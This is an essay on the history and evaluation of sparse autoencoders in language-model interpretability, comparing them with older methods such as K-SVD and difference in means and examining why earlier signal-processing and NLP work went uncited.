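Little of this was wasted on shrinkage, because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active atoms. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, from May 2024, is a better example of waste. Its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million atoms, and about 65% of them were dead. The dictionary was also trained with an ℓ1 penalty, although Wright and Sharkey had described the resulting shrinkage three months before the paper came out. The training may have started before then.

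Gemma Scope's main avoidable gap is that every SAE started from the same random seed, so users can't tell which atoms would reappear in another run. Checking this with a few runs from different seeds would have added little compute to a release of over 2,000 SAEs. The activations were already on disk, and training an SAE with 131,072 atoms on eight chips took 45 milliseconds per 4,096 activations, so a run on 8 billion activations would take about a day.

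Gemma Scope may also have used more data than it needed. Its SAEs with 16,384 atoms were trained on 4 billion activations, about 3,000 times as many as DB-KSVD needed for its reconstruction error to level off. But the error leveling off doesn't prove that DB-KSVD had found the right atoms.

Research time is harder to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Five of them changed how the SAE enforces sparsity, a problem for which statisticians had several good solutions by 2007. In the paper's tests, simple classifiers worked slightly better with codes from newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. The redesigns improved reconstruction and removed shrinkage, so the effort wasn't wasted, but much of it went into a problem with known solutions.

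### Conclusions that came too early

The Conjecture researchers concluded that simple SAEs were enough after testing them on artificial data whose directions barely overlapped. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also used artificial data with known features, but found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The older theory's guarantees depend on how much the atoms overlap and how many are active, which could have given researchers a reason not to generalize from the early test.

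Many researchers also hoped that SAEs would find a single correct set of a model's basic concepts that did not depend on the SAE's training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE split an atom for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for basic units in another way. The uniqueness theorems of 2006 and 2011 gave reason for caution much earlier, because they assume the right number of atoms and enough varied data.

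Interpretability researchers had their own evidence about how to choose the sparsity level. In its spring 2024 update, Google DeepMind's team reported that SAEs with more active atoms learned better dictionaries, even when the team later used those dictionaries to compute codes with few active atoms. The gated, TopK and JumpReLU papers of the following months still relied partly on the comparison that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later showed can favour the wrong atoms.

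The advice has not changed much since. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, recommends 30 to 60 active atoms for most users. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated about 200 for Gemma-2-2B. The models and dictionary sizes differ, so 200 may not be right for Gemma 3, but the gap is large enough to be worth testing.

### AxBench and the difference in means

One of the simplest ways to find a concept's direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, uses the same difference and adjusts it for how the data vary.

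In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with SAEs on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of Gemma Scope's atoms, so every concept had an atom that was supposed to match it. The methods that learn from labelled data got 144 artificial examples per concept.

One task was to detect the concept in a text. The score was the probability that a method ranked a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The other task was steering, which means changing the activations so that the model works the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0.

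| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, atom chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, atom chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means beat the SAE on both tasks. Choosing the atom with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor descriptions explain most of the gap on that task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions contribute to the gap. The detection task was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

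Choosing atoms with labelled examples did not improve steering. But the other old methods steered even worse than the SAE, and the difference in means steered much worse than prompting. AxBench is good evidence that SAEs did not justify the extra resources they needed for these tasks, but it doesn't show that an older method had solved steering.

### Replies on behalf of SAEs

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes most of the gap to the choice of atoms. Researchers usually choose an atom by the text that activates it, but that text is a poor predictor of how the atom affects the model's output. Choosing atoms by their influence on the output closed most of the gap.

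Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball", to find atoms whose activity predicted a tag. They filtered out atoms with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, several of the resulting sets steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The filter made only a modest difference, so the improvement probably came mainly from the better labels.

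This shows that some SAE atoms steer well, but not that an SAE has a good atom for any given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a list. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier. The LoRA scores came from the original concepts, and the new ones had no difference-in-means baseline, so it is unknown whether SAEs would still lose the AxBench comparison on them.

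Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they tuned it for each feature. Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept, so this difference probably explains little. Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs labelled data to find the atoms, which gives up part of what makes SAEs attractive.

### Kantamneni and colleagues on probing

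Probing means training a simple classifier to detect something from a model's activations, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. If SAE atoms match concepts, a classifier that uses only a few atoms should need less data and generalize better than one trained on the raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the tests, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, including logistic regression. They then added classifiers based on SAE codes to the candidates and chose again. If SAEs were useful, the new choice should have done better on the test data than the first.

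With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. With incorrect labels, an SAE classifier did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison. SAE classifiers often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One atom detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as AxBench's detection task. It did not activate on the French phrase, and it scored 0.64 on translated text.

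Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used a single dataset and, for both SAE codes and raw activations, took the maximum of each entry over all the tokens in a text. Taking the maximum makes sense for a code, where a high weight on any token means a concept is present, but a single coordinate of an activation usually has no such meaning. On 60 datasets, taking the maximum raised the SAE's win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against baselines that used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from all the tokens.

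Subhash and Josh, the two lead authors, write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times until they found a stronger baseline.

SAEs did better at revealing errors in data. One atom seemed to detect ungrammatical text, but its activations didn't match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong, and the atom did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. Logistic regression could also reveal such errors, but Subhash and Josh found the SAE considerably easier to use because tools for browsing its atoms already existed.

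The SAE papers of 2023 did not compare their codes with the original activations on benchmark tasks, although Faruqui and colleagues had done this for word vectors in 2015.

### Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the experiment that contributed to the decision. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen.

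An ordinary linear classifier was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A classifier with one SAE atom couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 atoms could, but it did clearly worse on the new examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also cited other groups' negative results on steering, probing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), along with known faults such as feature absorption. The few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but did not rule out returning to them. They still considered some projects valuable, including getting similar results from "other feature clustering or dictionary learning methods".

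Sam Marks objected that classification is a poor test of an SAE, because even a perfect decomposition might not improve a classifier. Relying on a few concepts doesn't necessarily help a classifier generalize. This is a fair criticism of comparing sparse classifiers with ordinary ones. But Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear classifiers on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did worse on the new examples than classifiers trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost relevant information, which is a fault of the decomposition.

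Another commenter in the discussion with Marks recalled a 2023 project in which the difference in means worked well for both classification and steering. The group didn't compare it with SAEs, which were just appearing, and published the results as a single figure in a larger paper. The baseline that beat SAEs in 2025 was already in use when the first SAE papers came out.

Some researchers consider the turn against SAEs an overcorrection. One is agarriga, who wrote *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, as agarriga acknowledges, but researchers can keep the unexplained part as a separate error term when they trace a computation through a model. If the error term matters, they know the SAE has missed something.

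### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Google DeepMind kept producing SAEs after the announcement. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope. The new SAEs use a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, one of the known faults of SAEs.

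Other groups have released SAE collections too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates public SAEs for Gemma, Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models. The Qwen collection, from 2026, excludes unusually large activations but does not specify the cutoff, so the paper had to test several.

Researchers mostly use these SAEs to explore models, for example to find features connected to a behaviour or to interpret a direction that another method found. Steering also remains an active topic. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the atoms with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and suggests adding atoms that represent parts of the same concept.

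*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) predicts how strongly one must amplify an atom to change the model's behaviour. Its predictors include the atom's highest cosine similarity to its neighbours, which is coherence measured for one atom instead of the whole dictionary. The rank correlation reached 0.546 in absolute value, so the overlaps between atoms help predict steering, but not well enough to replace experiments.

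### Which costs were avoidable

Shrinkage is the clearest example of an avoidable problem. The k-sparse autoencoder dates from 2013, and adopting it requires little more than changing the activation function. If SAE developers had started with it, they could have avoided the bias in the ℓ1 SAEs of 2022 to 2024 and some of the redesigns that followed. They would also have learned from Makhzani and Frey's paper about the risks of setting k too low.

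If interpretability researchers had paid attention to ICASSO earlier, they would have had more reason to repeat training runs before treating an SAE's atoms as the model's own concepts. They could have tested against simple baselines with even less reading, because they already knew logistic regression and the difference in means.

K-SVD could not have replaced SAEs in 2023 without the kind of engineering that later went into DB-KSVD. Even SAEs, which are simpler to train, needed a lot of infrastructure. To train one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data, Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they built shared servers that supplied several training runs at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes even greater engineering challenges. A classical algorithm trained on as much data would have faced many of the same problems.

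The older theorems would have helped SAE developers mainly as warnings. They could not have guaranteed uniqueness for an SAE of ordinary size, because the bounds require far more data than anyone could collect. Better encoders were not an obvious fix either, since iterative methods have had mixed results on language models.

Rediscovering a result can also be useful because it tests whether the result holds for a new kind of data. Wright and Sharkey confirmed shrinkage on a real language model and found a difference between common and rare features that the simple formula doesn't predict. But they could have made the same measurements, probably sooner, by setting out to test the known result.

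Archetypal analysis had the longest gap, 31 years, but the delay probably did little harm, because the archetypal SAE's stability seems to come from identical starting dictionaries. Someone might have checked the starting points earlier if they had paid closer attention to the local minima that Cutler and Breiman reported in 1994.

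## Why earlier work goes uncited or unused

Most of the older papers involved in these delays were well known in their own fields, and the first SAE papers cited several of them. Missing citations need a different explanation from partial borrowing, where researchers cite a paper but use only some of its ideas. Reading more widely helps when researchers haven't heard of earlier work, but not when they have found it and set it aside. Critics of the field have mostly written about missing citations.

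### Different words for the same object

Someone who searches for one name can miss papers that use another. Stephen Casper (2023), in *EIS V*, argued that AI safety researchers who study interpretability had renamed and repeated other people's work. His main example is "entanglement", a term that machine learning researchers had used since 2012 for concepts that a network mixes together across neurons. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues called neurons that mix concepts "polysemantic", and mentioned the research on entanglement only once, without a citation. Casper believes that they knew this research, and credits a 2022 paper with a much better discussion of related work. But by then two groups were studying the same problem under different names, and Casper suspects that the new terms had isolated them from each other.

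The terms overlap less than Casper suggests. Suppose a network with two neurons represents two concepts by the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both concepts affect both neurons, so the representation is entangled. But the directions are perpendicular, so a rotation would give each concept its own neuron, and there is no superposition. With three concepts in two dimensions, no rotation can give each concept its own neuron. Entanglement and polysemanticity are nearly the same idea, while superposition also means that there are more concepts than dimensions.

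Some readers of the post defended the safety researchers. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong for some of Casper's other examples, such as his comparison of explaining a network to program synthesis (generating a program from a description of what it should do). Another argued that reinventing an idea can be valuable in itself. Casper agreed that a new framing can be productive, but replied that in the case of superposition it had caused confusion and redundant work, which he said mattered more than the missing citations.

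Terminology also makes related work hard to find, even for people who are looking for it. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many papers unrelated to neural networks. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers that don't use the word "mechanistic". *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI research tool, notes that interpretability papers often use different terms for closely related mechanisms.

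Different terminology can't explain much of the gap between SAE research and signal processing. Cunningham and colleagues called their task sparse dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues put "dictionary learning" in their subtitle. A search for that phrase leads directly to K-SVD. New names better explain why earlier work on individual faults and fixes goes uncited. For example, shrinkage became "feature suppression", and replacing unused atoms became "neuron resampling".

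### Forums, company sites and two communities

Work on a forum or a company's website can circulate widely without reaching academics who mainly follow conferences and journals. It also does not go through peer review, where a referee might point out an earlier result. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that until mid-2023, researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities.

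Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the field's isolation from earlier work to its move from computer vision to language models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal algorithms from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. This was a new direction in computer vision. But when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been studying neurons and internal representations for years and had run their own workshop on the subject since 2018. Two communities now studied the same models with similar methods, and the label "mechanistic" often reflected which community a paper came from more than how the research was done. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools.

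The NLP work was well known in its own field. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, surveyed 138 people in NLP, and found that interpretability papers were central to the graph and well cited in the rest of NLP.

This split helps explain why the Conjecture report missed the NLP work on sparse codes for word vectors. It doesn't explain why results from signal processing went unused, because signal processing belonged to neither community.

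Where a paper is published is also a poor guide to how well it covers earlier work. Bricken and colleagues' paper, published on Anthropic's own site, covers earlier work on language better than Cunningham and colleagues' conference paper does.

A missing citation in a forum post also doesn't prove that the writers were unaware of earlier work. In the discussion of Casper's post, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, duplicated academic research on causal abstraction. One of the method's developers replied that they had known this research well and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to correct this in the formal paper.

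Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a similar divide between research on AI safety and AI ethics. They analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. This is only indirect evidence about interpretability, because the study covers a different divide, counts co-authors instead of citations, and leaves out preprints and forum posts.

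The history of SAEs fits the finding that a few people provide most of the connections. Bruno Olshausen and Romeo Valentin each linked the older field to the newer one.

The two interpretability communities have since moved closer together. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP researchers now speak at mechanistic interpretability events, and that mechanistic researchers submit more work to general machine learning conferences. They also say that many NLP researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label partly because it attracted funding and students. Saphra co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes SAEs as built directly on decades of sparse coding and traces the history of interpretability back to the 1960s. The survey also compares SAEs with PCA, ICA, NMF and other dictionary learning methods, presenting the older methods as alternatives to SAEs as well as predecessors.

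### What newcomers read

People who learn a field from recent guides tend to cite what those guides cite. Saphra and Wiegreffe list three popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability whose accounts of language models begin in 2021 or 2022. Casper reports often hearing safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start a project rather than spend much time on the literature. In a 2022 survey that Casper co-wrote, work by the safety community made up a significant part of only 4 of 21 subsections, so a newcomer who read only that community's papers would have missed most of the subject.

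Guides can also spread a wrong attribution. Activation patching means replacing part of a network's internal state and observing the effect on the output. A 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, attributed the method to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Anyone who learned it from the guide would probably cite the 2022 paper. SAE developers overlooked nested dropout in much the same way.

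The evidence for this cause is mostly anecdotal, and the Conjecture report counts against a simple version of it. The report cites work from the 1990s but misses SPINE, an NLP paper from 2018, so its literature search went back far enough but covered too little of NLP.

### Speed of publication and the age of references

Researchers in a fast-moving field have to read many new papers to keep up, which leaves less time for old ones. Three studies measured whether references in NLP and machine learning have become more recent.

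*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) collected the references of papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) used preprints to compare NLP with other fields. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) sampled a much larger database covering all of science.

| Study | Data | Result |
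|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | about 71,500 NLP papers up to 2021 | references at least ten years old fell from about 30% in 2014 to 17.5% in 2021 |
| Nguyen and Eger | about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields, 2013 to 2022 | average age fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and rose from 13.3 to 14.7 in statistical methodology |
| Wahle and colleagues | samples from about 240 million papers in 20 fields, 1980 to 2023 | citation of older work fell by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning from their peaks |

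All three studies found a shift towards recent work, but their figures are hard to compare. For NLP, Nguyen and Eger put the share of references at least ten years old below 4% in 2022, while Singh and colleagues found 17.5% a year earlier. Wahle and colleagues give 12.8% as both the fall in the average age of references and the fall in the share older than ten years.

By a rough calculation, longer reference lists explain about 70% of the fall in the share of old references. Singh and colleagues found that the average NLP paper had 42% more references in 2021 than in 2014. If the number of old references per paper had stayed the same, their share would still have dropped from 30% to about 21%. The rest of the fall comes from a drop of about one-sixth in the number of old references per paper.

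Nguyen and Eger argue that references get younger because fast-growing fields produce new knowledge quickly, not because of a bias against old work. A simple model supports them. If a field's output doubles at regular intervals and authors choose references evenly from everything published so far, the average age of a reference is about 1.4 times the doubling time. The number of machine learning preprints grew about 20-fold from 2013 to 2022, doubling roughly every two years, so the model predicts an average age of about three years. The actual average is 7.6 years. The comparison is rough because machine learning hadn't always grown so fast, and some of the growth came from more people posting preprints.

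Wahle and colleagues disagree that growth explains the trend. They divided the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the result for NLP still fell by 10.4%. But this adjustment can't rule out growth as the cause. If growth makes references younger, the adjustment should raise the figures for years with more papers, but dividing by a larger number lowers them.

None of these studies looks at interpretability separately, and citing mostly recent papers doesn't prove that researchers overlooked anything. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that only an expert can judge whether a paper leaves out relevant older work.

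Wahle and colleagues also found that the mathematics papers cited in NLP are about 13 years old on average, while the engineering papers are only 4.1 years old. This more specific result may matter more for SAEs, because much of dictionary learning comes from signal processing, a branch of engineering. The K-SVD paper was 17 years old when the SAE papers of 2023 appeared.

Fast publication can also reduce repetition. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers at the machine learning conference ICLR from 2017 to 2025, suggests that preprints spread ideas early enough that researchers who might have made the same discovery in parallel cite each other instead. The SAE remedies of 2024 fit this pattern, since the gated SAE paper cited Wright and Sharkey's post on shrinkage from two months earlier. Preprints don't help researchers find a paper from 2006, but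 working quickly doesn't prevent them from finding older work either. The TopK paper came out in the same busy period and traced shrinkage back to Tibshirani's 1996 work.

### Ideas too familiar to cite

When an idea becomes common knowledge, researchers sometimes use it without citing its source. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." A missing citation can therefore be a sign of an idea's success. Few papers cite the inventor of the average, for example.

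Some ideas may go uncited because people consider them common knowledge. This may be why the JumpReLU paper doesn't cite a source for hard thresholding. The difference in means may be another example, since people can use it without thinking of Fisher. But it is hard to tell from a paper alone whether its authors thought an idea was common knowledge or didn't know where it came from.

Merton's explanation doesn't fit dictionary learning as a whole. The first SAE papers cited Olshausen and Field for the basic idea, even though it was nearly 30 years old and widely known. Barez and colleagues still cite papers from 1901 and 1933 for PCA, so old and familiar ideas don't always lose their citations. Obliteration also leaves an idea in use after people stop citing its source, whereas partial borrowing keeps the citation but leaves some of the source's ideas unused.

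### Citations without use

A citation count gives a passing mention the same weight as a result that shaped the whole paper. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined how papers on AI safety and AI ethics engage with each other's field. Only about 5% of the papers (163) engaged with the other field in any depth. Among safety papers that referred to ethics, the most common form of deeper engagement appeared in just 6.7%, and it kept the two fields' concerns separate.

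Comparisons are a better sign of use than citations. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) examined interpretability and explainability papers at three major machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. About 74% of the papers claimed to compare their work with existing methods, and the share ranged from 69% to 82% across the six meetings covered. Any existing method counts, so the share that compared their work with older methods may be lower. For example, the JumpReLU paper would qualify because it compared its SAEs with gated and TopK versions that were only a few months old.

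Researchers prefer recent baselines partly because they take less work to run. Adding a citation takes a minute, but a fair comparison with an old algorithm can take months of engineering. Valentin and colleagues had to redesign K-SVD before they could run it on millions of activations, whereas a recent SAE often comes with code that works on the same models. Reviewers may also be more likely to ask for a comparison with last year's best method than with one from 2006.

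Researchers can also have good reasons not to use a result they cite. Bricken and colleagues explained why they set the classical algorithms aside. Chanin and colleagues left tree-structured sparse coding for future work, which is reasonable for a paper meant to describe the problem. These decisions become a problem when nobody follows up on the older work. More complete bibliographies wouldn't have changed either decision, but fast public implementations of the older algorithms might have.

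### AI literature search

Language models could help with several of these problems because they can match a description of a research question to papers that use different words. *Mechanist* includes a search system built for this purpose. The system organizes interpretability research by what each paper studies, where it applies and which method it uses, and it covers blogs that academic databases leave out. It also searches a larger database of research from other sciences.

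The evidence on how AI tools affect citations is mixed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared scientists' references before and after they began using language models, with non-users as a control group. Users became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and also cited newer and less-cited work. More variety should help researchers find neglected results, but a shift to newer papers makes them less likely to find old ones. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), de Vaan, one of the study's researchers, describes the change as a broader search. The team couldn't judge whether the new citations were appropriate.

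*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that, in experiments by Algaba and colleagues, language models that chose references themselves favoured recent and highly cited papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) also found a preference for highly cited papers, and for papers that develop existing ideas over those that disrupt them. Such a model might well suggest the lasso or K-SVD, which are famous, but would be less likely to suggest Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem on imperfect reconstructions.

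*Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that language models can also cite older work than people do. For five of the six models tested, the difference was largest in citations that contrast a paper with earlier work. Four of those models cited papers that were 1.6 to 3.1 years older than the ones people cited for the same purpose, a statistically significant difference. This might add more old papers to bibliographies without making their results more useful, since a contrast may only show that the new work is different.

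Wider use of AI in science may also increase repetition. The University of Chicago's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities* describes a study that linked AI use to a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists study and 22% less engagement between scientists. Research concentrated on popular topics with less interaction between papers, which led to more overlapping work. The study covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't show that literature search causes these effects.

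These studies measure the age, variety and popularity of references, not whether a tool finds the right predecessor in another field. Researchers could test this directly using the history of SAEs. They could describe problems such as shrinkage, unused atoms and disagreement between runs without using their technical names, then check whether a search tool returns the relaxed lasso, K-SVD and ICASSO. They would need to hide papers that already make the connection, since the tool could otherwise repeat those papers' findings.
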